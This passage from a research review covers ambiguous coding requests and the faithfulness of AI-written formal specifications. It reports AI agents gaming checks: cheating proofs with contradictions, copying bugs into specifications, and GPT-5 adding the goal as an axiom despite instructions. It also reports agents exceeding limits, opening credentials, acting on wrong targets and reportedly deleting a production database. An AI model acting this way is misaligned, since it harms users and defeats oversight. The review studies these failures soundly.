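| Easy | 75 of 100 | 32 | 39 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 52 of 100 | 6 | 44 | 2 | 0 |

The proofs worked, since no verified program gave a wrong answer. But most of the programs would have been useless in the contest because the formal specification left out the limits on time and memory. Translation into Python, a slow language, probably accounts for some of the failures.

Zhao and colleagues found the same problem when they used a language model to judge whether each verified program implemented the requested algorithm. This check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some of the rejected programs relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others were simpler versions of the algorithm that met the specification but left out what makes it fast.

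In five cases, agents in the study by Ye, Lou and colleagues replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that behaved correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the user cares about speed, which the specification didn't cover.

A proof can also miss mistakes in behaviour. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language for high-assurance programs. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one set of parameters. A key-derivation routine had data in transposed order but still passed every proof obligation. Only weaker checks caught such defects: published test values, trials against other implementations, and people reading the specifications.

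### Short theorems and long specifications

AI provers have advanced in mathematics as well. Harmonic reports that its system Aristotle solved and formally verified several problems posed by Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. Ganguly and colleagues report proofs for 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition and for all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Once Lean has accepted such a proof, a mathematician mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. The statement is often short, and it can use definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. People can still get a statement wrong, but many experts know what a famous problem means and have a reason to check the formal version. The statement also doesn't have to cover speed or network failures, as a software specification might.

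Software specifications tend to be longer, and fewer people read them. The median specification in Verina is only four lines long, but the programs it covers are tiny. In the benchmark by Li and Wang, the average program has 171 lines of Rust and its specification has 87 lines of Lean. The 43 repositories of Ye, Lou and colleagues have 2,705 specifications, about 63 each. A company's internal software has no community of experts who already know what it should do.

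*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. Its example is an engineer who reads a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of generated code. That is one line of specification for every 200 lines of code, compared with about one for every two in Li and Wang's benchmark. The 25 lines are an illustration, not a measurement, but the ratio may improve for large systems, where a short description of outward behaviour can cover a lot of internal code.

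*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives some support for the view that the limit has moved from proving to specifying. AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, with 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. Most of those lines are proofs, which nobody has to read. People also don't have to fully trust most of the specifications of individual functions, because an error that conflicts with another part of the kernel makes the proof of the top-level theorem fail.

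This makes verifying a kernel more like verifying mathematics, since people can concentrate on one theorem and the definitions behind it. But proving the top-level theorem exposes only the mistakes that block the proof. If a function's specification omits something the user cares about and the theorem doesn't depend on it, the proof still succeeds.

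## How often are requests ambiguous or incomplete, and what does that cost?

Coding agents usually start from a request in English rather than a finished specification. Estimates of the share of requests that are unclear range from under a fifth to more than four fifths, depending on the tasks, the model and how researchers judge whether a request is flawed.

### What the 43.58% figure counts

In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Jia, Morris and colleagues present SpecFix, a tool that rewrites unclear programming problems. SpecFix samples 20 programs from a model for each description and runs them on the same inputs. If all 20 behave alike and pass the examples in the description, it leaves the text unchanged. Otherwise, it tries to rewrite the description. On average across four models and three benchmarks, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions.

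Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, cite this as the share of descriptions that contain "actionable ambiguity". But it is the share that SpecFix rewrote, and nobody checked whether each of those texts really had two reasonable readings. The rate also varies a great deal:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
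| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1% | 19.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.7% | 16.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 31.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.1% | 33.1% | 81.7% |

SpecFix rewrote about twice as many HumanEval+ descriptions with GPT-4o as with DeepSeek-V3, although both models were given the same text. The number of rewrites therefore partly measures how consistent a model is.

The LiveCodeBench column is odd, because the benchmark's problems come from programming contests and are specified in much more detail than the short exercises in the other two benchmarks. Difficulty is a likelier explanation than ambiguity. The models solved only 29% to 38% of these problems with the original text, and 20 programs can produce different outputs simply because they have different bugs. Rewriting also helped less on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-4o's success rate on the descriptions that SpecFix changed rose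 from 21.3% to 25.4%, compared with a rise from 58.2% to 72.3% on HumanEval+.

An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025), left out LiveCodeBench and GPT-4o-mini and reported 23.93%. About a quarter is probably a better estimate for short exercises, though it can miss cases too. One task asks for a program that removes repeated connections from a graph, which has the same two readings as "remove duplicates". All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed the wrong reading, and only an example in the description exposed the mistake.

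### Bug reports and hidden tests

The benchmark SWE-bench is closer to real work. It gives an agent a code repository and a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request), and grades the agent's change with the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The agent never sees these tests, so they work as a hidden specification.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. These percentages are probably somewhat high, because three people labelled each task and only the harshest label counted.

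In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its "copy" argument. The tests require the function to raise a deprecation warning with specific wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't read. The report isn't necessarily bad, since people write issues for maintainers who know the project and can ask questions.

OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed the review and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score on these tasks was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the flawed tasks had lowered the original scores.

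Eighteen months later the company gave up on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of one particular solution. For a task in the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions.
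- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark, and three developers had already reviewed each of them. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

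OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers during training, which can hide a gap in the request. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions the parameter from a later version of Django, the web framework. A model can sometimes supply an unstated requirement, but here it relied on having seen the real fix in training, which won't work for a company's private code.

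### Unclear goals, context and constraints

The audits count flawed requests but don't compare how much harm different gaps do. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six unclear versions of each of 48 clearly specified tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting directory permissions. A clear request has a goal (what to produce), context (which sources and tools to use) and constraints (what the agent must not do), and each unclear version either makes one of these ambiguous or leaves it out.

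Huang and colleagues tested five models, each with four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls. They ran each of the 20 model-harness pairs three times on each of the seven versions of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run is complete if it does the work that the clear request describes, compliant if it breaks none of that request's rules, and successful if it is both.

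| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked for information | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
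| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. An unclear constraint lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Unclear context lowered completion by 51.3 points and raised the average number of tokens by more than 60%, probably because agents had to search more possible sources. In all three cases, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did.

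OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models on clear requests but the lowest on unclear ones.

### Security rules that nobody states

Most users would notice an unclear goal quickly, because the agent asks a question or fails to deliver what they wanted. A broken constraint is harder to notice because the result can look perfect. In a task about analysing access logs, 12 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro produced reports that were identical byte for byte, but in five of those runs the agent had broken the rules on what it could read, which was visible only in the record of its actions.

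Many of the benchmark's constraints are security requirements, such as a ban on opening credentials or private account data. Users can easily leave these out because they seem too obvious to mention. The meeting-scheduling task shows what changes when the rule disappears from the request:

| | Clear request | Constraint missing |
|---|---|---|
| Work to do | Find three valid meeting slots and draft an invitation | The same |
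| Access rule | Don't use tools that expose credentials, protected profiles or validation packets | No ban, and an invitation to use any validation material that seems useful |
| Description of the validation-packet tool | Exports privileged material, exposes credentials and isn't needed | Gets the complete validation packet for the task |

An agent that opens the packet can still find the right slots and write a good invitation. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing of model and harness, GLM-5.3 in Codex, on 33 tasks where every version offered the same two kinds of restricted tool. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of the 99 runs with a clear request, 56 of the 99 where the constraint was ambiguous, and 98 of the 99 where it was missing.

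Stating the rule therefore made a very large difference, but the experiment exaggerates the harm from merely forgetting to state it. The request that omits the rule also encourages the agent to look at the restricted material, so a user who wrote it could hardly complain if the agent did. This design partly explains the 0% success rate.

The ambiguous version still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the packet as something the agent needs for the final submission. The agent gets no warning about what the packet contains, so it has to guess. Compliance with the original rules fell to 46.6%.

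These results concern what agents do while they work, but the code they write can have a similar fault. For example, a web form can save a user's data correctly and also let an attacker read it. If the tests check only whether the form saves data, the unsafe form will still pass.

### How much could questions recover?

The agents in AM-Bench could ask for information, but nobody answered. Huang and colleagues estimated what complete answers would have achieved by giving each run the score

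(1 − C) × J + C × F.

C is 1 if the agent asked for information and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the clear version of the same task. A run is scored J if the agent asked nothing and F if it asked.

On this estimate, answers would raise success by 15.3 points for unclear goals and 8.1 points for unclear context. For unclear constraints, the gain would be only about 3 points, leaving compliance at just 30.1%, mainly because agents seldom asked about constraints. An agent can see that it doesn't know what to produce when the goal is missing, but it has no similar sign that a constraint is missing.

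The estimate is optimistic about how much the agents' questions helped, because it assumes that every answer restores all the missing information and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. But it can't show what agents would achieve if they asked more often. How often they asked depended considerably on the harness. Agents running in NullClaw asked for information in 26.6% of the unclear runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

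### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent may guess instead of stopping or asking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine operations on software projects and servers, such as deleting old branches of a repository or rolling back a release. They based each operation on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

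Each operation has 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the operation affects a contained area or a shared production system. The surroundings and the correct action stay the same. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and turned off all requests for human confirmation.

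A program compares the system before and after each run and checks for two kinds of error. A wrong-target error is an action on an object other than the intended one, and an out-of-scope error is doing more than the task required. If a user wants one old branch deleted, deleting a different branch is a wrong-target error, while deleting the right branch and several others is an out-of-scope error.

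Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs contained at least one of these errors, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives this range for all runs, but its introduction gives it only for runs in which the agent acted. Vague targets, such as "the old one" when several objects fit, caused most of the wrong-target errors. Out-of-scope errors were concentrated in operations on running systems. Telling the agent that the operation affected a shared or production system hardly made it less likely to act.

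In AM-Bench, by contrast, agents with unclear goals mostly broke no rules but failed to finish, though its instructions differ from those in UnderSpecBench. When AM-Bench removes a goal, the agent may have nothing left to do. In its file-summary task, for example, the remaining request consists of a file name and some restrictions. UnderSpecBench usually leaves a recognisable operation and several plausible targets, so agents can easily guess.

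AM-Bench's scoring also differs. It checks whether the agent produced the intended result and kept to the access rules, so changing the wrong object may count only as an unfinished task. Such a score can miss harm as serious as the loss of a database. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent reportedly had a task in a test environment but deleted the company's production database and its backups.

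Human confirmation might catch some of these errors, but people tend to approve requests without much scrutiny. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic figures cited by Ji and colleagues. Benchmarks that count only finished tasks also miss these errors. In UnderSpecBench, agents that acted more often could appear more successful while making more wrong-target and out-of-scope errors.

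### When a vaguer prompt gives better code

A less specific request does not always lead to worse code. Akli and colleagues tested ten models on HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, changing each description in several ways, such as replacing precise words with vaguer ones or removing a single constraint.

| Change to the description | Average effect on HumanEval | Average effect on LiveCodeBench |
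|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A HumanEval problem is typically a function signature and a short description. A LiveCodeBench problem also has a list of constraints, a description of the input format and several worked examples, so a model can often recover a detail missing from one part by using another. Studies that use only short exercises, including the one by Larbi and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much a single gap reduces correctness when the request is detailed.

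The average changes on LiveCodeBench are also small partly because gains and losses offset each other. With vaguer wording, the average model solved 41 problems it had previously failed and failed 43 it had previously solved. On 47 problems, at least two models went from failing to passing and none went the other way. In 33 of these cases the wording had been made vaguer, and in 14 a constraint had been removed.

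The proposed explanation is that models associate some words with the wrong solution. One problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. With the original text, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 rather than 11. After the researchers deleted the line saying that a road's length is at most a billion, the model solved the problem. They suspect that this limit and a nearby warning about overflow had led the model to the wrong formula.

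In another problem, replacing "currency" with "resource" led a model to process a chain of exchanges in the right order. Other improvements had less to do with understanding the problem. Of the 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 newly solved after a constraint was removed, Akli and colleagues attributed 21 to how the program read its input.

The count of 47 could be due to chance, though, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's output. If each model's new passes and failures had fallen on the 1,055 problems at random, around 40 problems would have met the same criterion for vaguer wording and a little over 20 for removed constraints, both more than were observed. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and accept that some of the improvements may be due to chance.

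Many of the shorter prompts were also no less clear about what the user wanted. At least two models newly solved 27 problems after a constraint was removed, and in 20 of these the deleted line limited the size or value of the input. Such a limit can affect which algorithm is fast enough, but it rarely changes which output is correct.

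## How faithful are the formal specifications that AI systems write?

Even a clear request must be translated from English into formal language before a verifier can use it. Early results were modest. Endres and colleagues, who supplied the "remove duplicates" example, also tested model-written postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, and caught about one bug in eight. In newer studies, models write complete specifications, which are tested for whether they accept wrong behaviour or reject right behaviour.

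### Hacks as tests

Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, an agent received the English statement, the Verus documentation, a worked example and three sample tests. It then wrote a precondition and a postcondition. A specification counted as faithful only if it gave the right verdict on every hidden test.

A Verus specification is a logical formula, which a computer can't normally run, so the researchers extended Verus to turn many such formulas into Rust functions that accept or reject a concrete case. The cases came from Codeforces. Its official tests contain valid inputs with correct outputs, which a specification should accept. The cases to reject come mostly from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. The precondition should reject any input that Codeforces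 rules invalid. If the input is valid but the program's answer is wrong, the postcondition should reject that answer.

| Model | Accepts every valid input and correct output | Also rejects every invalid input and wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
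| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would look almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding cases of every kind also lowers the scores, steeply for the first few dozen in each category and then hardly at all. More hacks of the same sort would therefore expose few new faults, though a specification can still have a fault that no competitor exploited.

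The open-weight models at the bottom of the table often failed because they wrote invalid Verus code. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failed specifications, by contrast, 191 compiled but had the wrong meaning, and only 54 didn't compile. The model usually interpreted the tasks correctly. When Agarwal and colleagues had it write Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, it solved 153.

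GPT-5.3-Codex's mistakes also varied from run to run. It succeeded on 56% to 58% of the problems in each of three runs, but on only 34.8% in all three and on 75.6% in at least one. So for many problems, the model can write a faithful specification but doesn't do so reliably.

### What the wrong specifications got wrong

Some specifications leave out a guarantee about the input. In one problem, the input is a list of n rectangles, of which at least n − 1 share a common point, and the program has to find such a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates of each rectangle but did not require the common point. Even a correct program can't be verified against these specifications, because they allow inputs that have no answer.

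Other specifications accept wrong outputs. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers in a pair aren't both even, so its postcondition accepts 3 and 6. Another problem asks for the four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given measure. The same model wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles but never used it, so its postcondition accepts any rectangle the sticks can form.

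The remaining common fault is rejecting correct outputs. For a problem about counting grid points inside a set of circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated formula that rejected correct counts, while Opus 4.6 correctly counted the points column by column. Permissive postconditions are the most dangerous of these faults, as in the binary-search example.

### When a successful proof is bad news

These agents saw only the problem statement. In practice the code often exists already, and it may contain the bug that verification should catch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models an English requirement and a C program without telling them whether the program was correct. Human competitors had written the 1,403 programs, of which 500 were correct and 903 wrong. The model wrote a specification in ACSL, a contract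 language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it.

If a program is wrong, a proof that it meets a faithful specification must fail. If the proof succeeds, the specification is faulty, which can happen in two ways. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list but returns the first one. The condition "the result is in the list" is too weak, because both a correct program and this one satisfy it. The condition "the result is the first number in the list" copies the bug from the code and states it as the requirement. The proof succeeds with either condition, but once somebody fixes the bug, the corrected program will fail the second.

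| Specifications for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid ACSL | 176 | 390 | 413 |
| Proof failed, specification matches the requirement | 235 | 219 | 222 |
| Proof failed, specification doesn't match it | 156 | 109 | 103 |
| Proof failed, unclear | 303 | 116 | 82 |
| Proof succeeded, misled by the code | 27 | 36 | 48 |
| Proof succeeded, too weak | 6 | 33 | 35 |

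Each model exposed only about a quarter of the wrong programs for the right reason. This figure may understate GPT-5.5's ability, because many of its specifications were too complex for the researchers' tools to classify, and all three models ran with reasoning turned off.

A successful proof is more useful as evidence the more often correct programs pass verification compared with wrong ones. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones passed, so a pass made it much more likely that a program was correct. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 14.6% and 9.2%. Because the collection contains more wrong programs than correct ones, over half of the programs that passed with its specifications were wrong.

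The study's division between misled and weak specifications is rough. The researchers classified the specifications automatically, by running each wrong program on tests with its specification as a run-time contract and counting the violations. But if a program meets its specification, a violation should occur only on an input that the precondition excludes. A postcondition that copies the bug exactly would cause no violations, so it would be classed as weak. Human labels for a sample of 150 specifications agreed only moderately with the automatic ones, but they also included more misled specifications (48) than weak ones (27).

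### Lean statements with the wrong meaning

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because textbook statements are usually precise. Lean compiles a statement if its syntax and types are correct, even if it doesn't have the intended meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and the AI judges GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

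An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Three people then reviewed all 67 compiled translations that the judges had rejected. The majority found 54 unfaithful and the other 13 faithful.

One of the 54 is about a non-empty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook's conclusion that the set contains the identity matrix relies on the unstated assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity, so the translated statement is false. The Lean text looks almost identical to the English, and one of the three reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

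Lean's error messages helped the agent, but they also led to many of its unfaithful translations, since an agent can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number of compiled translations that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76.

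Newer models did much better. Without tools, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled on the first attempt. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted the translations of 83% of the statements for each model. An AI review of the 54 rejections found only four real translation errors. If that is right, nearly all the translations that compiled were faithful. However, the researchers didn't review the accepted translations, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

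Even a proof of the translated statement adds little assurance. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that translated answers to math problems into Lean statements and proved 314 of them. Based on one person's audit of 45 examples, the researchers estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but has nothing to do with the problem.

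### False steps that become provable

People also use autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal one, to check a model's reasoning step by step. This check works only if a false step is still false after translation. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems. They had a model introduce an error into each step, gave both versions to a translator, and had a prover try to prove or disprove the translations. If the prover proves the translation of an altered step, the translator has "silently corrected" the error.

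In one example, a step assumes 3^x = 5, and the benchmark makes the step false by changing a 45 in it to 51. The specialised translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the altered step's assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one.

All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was generally also the most likely to turn a false step into a provable one. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this less often, but they are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is probably a side effect of training translators to produce statements that Lean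 can prove.

The method finds only errors that change whether a statement is true. A translator could get a perfect score by turning every correct step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1", so the true rates of unfaithful translation are at least as high as the measured ones.

### Textbook protocols instead of real systems

A model of a whole system can also be unfaithful by behaving differently from the real software. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems write TLA+ models of eleven pieces of real software, including etcd, ZooKeeper and a simple operating-system lock. A TLA+ model defines the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The benchmark first checks that the model is valid and runs. To test conformance, it then records what the real software does and looks for the same sequence of steps in the model. It also checks invariants,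 which are properties that must always hold, such as that only one thread at a time can hold a lock.

Leading LLMs score near 100% on syntax but average only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, according to daily.dev's summary of a 2026 SIGOPS post by the benchmark's creators. Some of the TLA+ specifications enter states that the real system never reaches, and others miss states that it always reaches. The post, *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, distinguishes modelling etcd from reciting the paper on Raft, the published protocol that etcd uses to keep its servers in agreement. A recited protocol can be valid TLA+ and still describe a different system from etcd.

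This is almost the reverse of the problem with the C programs, where the AI models sometimes followed the code when they should have followed the requirement. In SysMoBench they should follow the code, bugs included, because engineers use the formal model to find out what the real system can do. They often follow the published protocol instead. In both cases, a specification can look plausible because it closely matches a text the AI model has seen, even though it should match something else.

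### Flawed reference answers

Many studies score AI translations against reference translations, which also contain errors. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 reference statements in ProofNet, a widely used Lean benchmark. The audit found 204 (56%) unfaithful, including 104 that are mathematically false. An earlier check, described in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), had found mistakes in 118 of 371 statements. The newer audit also found between 4.8% and 60% of the references unfaithful in each of six other benchmarks.

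The 56% describes the reference answers that researchers grade AI translators against, not the translators' own errors. Mistakes in those answers still affect the translators' scores, because no prover can prove a false reference, and a translator that happens to repeat a reference's mistake gets credit for it.

Even careful human formalizations can contain mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated statements from 50 research papers into Lean and reviewed them. Audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The faults in half of CLEVER's references were therefore not an isolated case, and a fair standard for AI-written specifications is well below perfection.

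### How reliable are AI judges?

Because expert references are expensive, researchers often ask another model whether a specification is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues measured how well this works by having GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own Verus specifications. The model approved 49 of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed at least one test (25.7%), and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test (7.7%).

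Zhang and colleagues used two judges to check translations by Harmonic's system Aristotle. Only six of the translations that compiled were unfaithful, and the judges accepted two of them. Six is too few for a firm estimate, but the result gives no reason to think that this pair misses fewer errors than GPT-5.3-Codex did. People confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the judges accepted, but most of Aristotle's translations were faithful, so even a careless judge would have been right most of the time.

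Judges also raise false alarms, which matter more as the systems they judge improve. Suppose a share e of a system's translations is unfaithful, and the judge accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are justified is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones, 79% of its rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. A low error rate in the translations would explain why so few of GPT-5.2's objections to GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 held up. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave essentially identical translations by the two models a 10 and a 2.

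Some apparent false alarms are errors in the human labels. *Fyan* (2026) describes a judge that rejected 39 statements people had labelled consistent with the original text. After the researchers rechecked all 300 statements in the test and changed 56 labels, only 10 of those 39 false alarms remained. In a separate review for *SemantEq* (2026), researchers changed 102 labels, all from equivalent to not equivalent. The original labels were clearly lenient, but not every change corrects an oversight, because the researchers in each review used their own definition of a match.

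### Do models weaken specifications on purpose?

The results from FaithformBench fit Tolmach and Klaus's worry about rewarding agents for completed proofs, as does another result from the C programs. GPT-5.5's specification verified in 36.6% of cases when Wang and colleagues showed it only a correct program, but in 25.2% when they also showed it the requirement.

In one of their examples, the requirement defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the program computes the number of cells directly as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that repeats this formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it wrote the step-by-step definition. This captures more of what the user wanted, but the verifier could not connect it with the formula. Rewarding an agent for successful verification therefore encourages it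 to copy the code into the specification.

However, an incentive doesn't show that models respond to it. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for such behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each model had to translate English premises into Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion or its opposite. The researchers count a translation error as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. This definition concerns the result, so the study can't establish what a model intended.

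Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when one model wrote both the translation and the proof. To put pressure on the models, the researchers told them to prove that a conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. In some runs they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When the models couldn't find a proof, they mostly reported failure. An AI judge found that 95 of the 124 proofs that led to a wrong answer used faithful translations. Unfaithful translations were more common with the hint (17 cases, or 35%) than without it (12 cases, or 16%), but these counts are small.

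GPT-5 behaved differently when the researchers fixed the translation before asking for a proof. Despite an instruction to leave the axioms alone, it added new ones in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion it had to prove. This tended to happen after a failed attempt. In at least one case, GPT-5 proved the conclusion this way and still answered "uncertain", so adding an axiom wasn't always an attempt to deceive.

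Added axioms are easy to find by comparing the two versions. The study was much less able to detect a mistranslation that stays the same throughout. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both as the same formula, which made the proof trivial. The AI judge missed the fault, even though this consequence appeared in the model's written reasoning. The researchers checked only a sample of the correct answers, of which this was one, so they may have missed similar cases.

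The study also used prompts to create pressure, whereas the worry about incentives is mainly about training. Two models from 2025 usually reported failure on short logic puzzles, but this is weak evidence about how an agent would behave after months of training that rewards verified software.

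## Can ambiguity be detected from a model's own answers?

If a model misreads an ambiguous request, it can repeat the mistake in both the program and the formal specification. The most common way to catch this early is to ask the model for the same program several times and check whether the results behave differently. This exposes some ambiguous requests but misses those that the model misreads the same way every time.

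### Grouping programs by what they do

The method has four steps:

1. Have a model write several programs for the same request, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Generate a shared set of inputs.
3. Run every program on every input.
4. Group the programs that give identical outputs.

The method counts more than one group of answers as a sign of ambiguity, but it also depends on inputs that separate the possible readings. "Remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that repeats. The input [1,2,3,2,4] separates these readings, but [1,2,3] does not, because no number repeats.

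In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) turn the differences into questions for the user. Their tool gives the model one program from each group and prompts it to identify which part of the request allows the difference. The model then writes the questions, the tool adds the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether to sort in ascending or descending order. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, asked five, including one about the programming language, though the request came with a Python function signature.

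ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of the 427 tasks in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. After ten people answered its questions, the success rate of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on the whole collection rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. These people hadn't written the requests, so they learned the intent from the unit tests, which also graded the final programs. Some of the gain could come from details of the tests leaking into their answers. But GPT-4 improved by almost as much, from 51.5% to 60.2%, on a version with about a hundred tests per task.

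### Rewriting the request without a user

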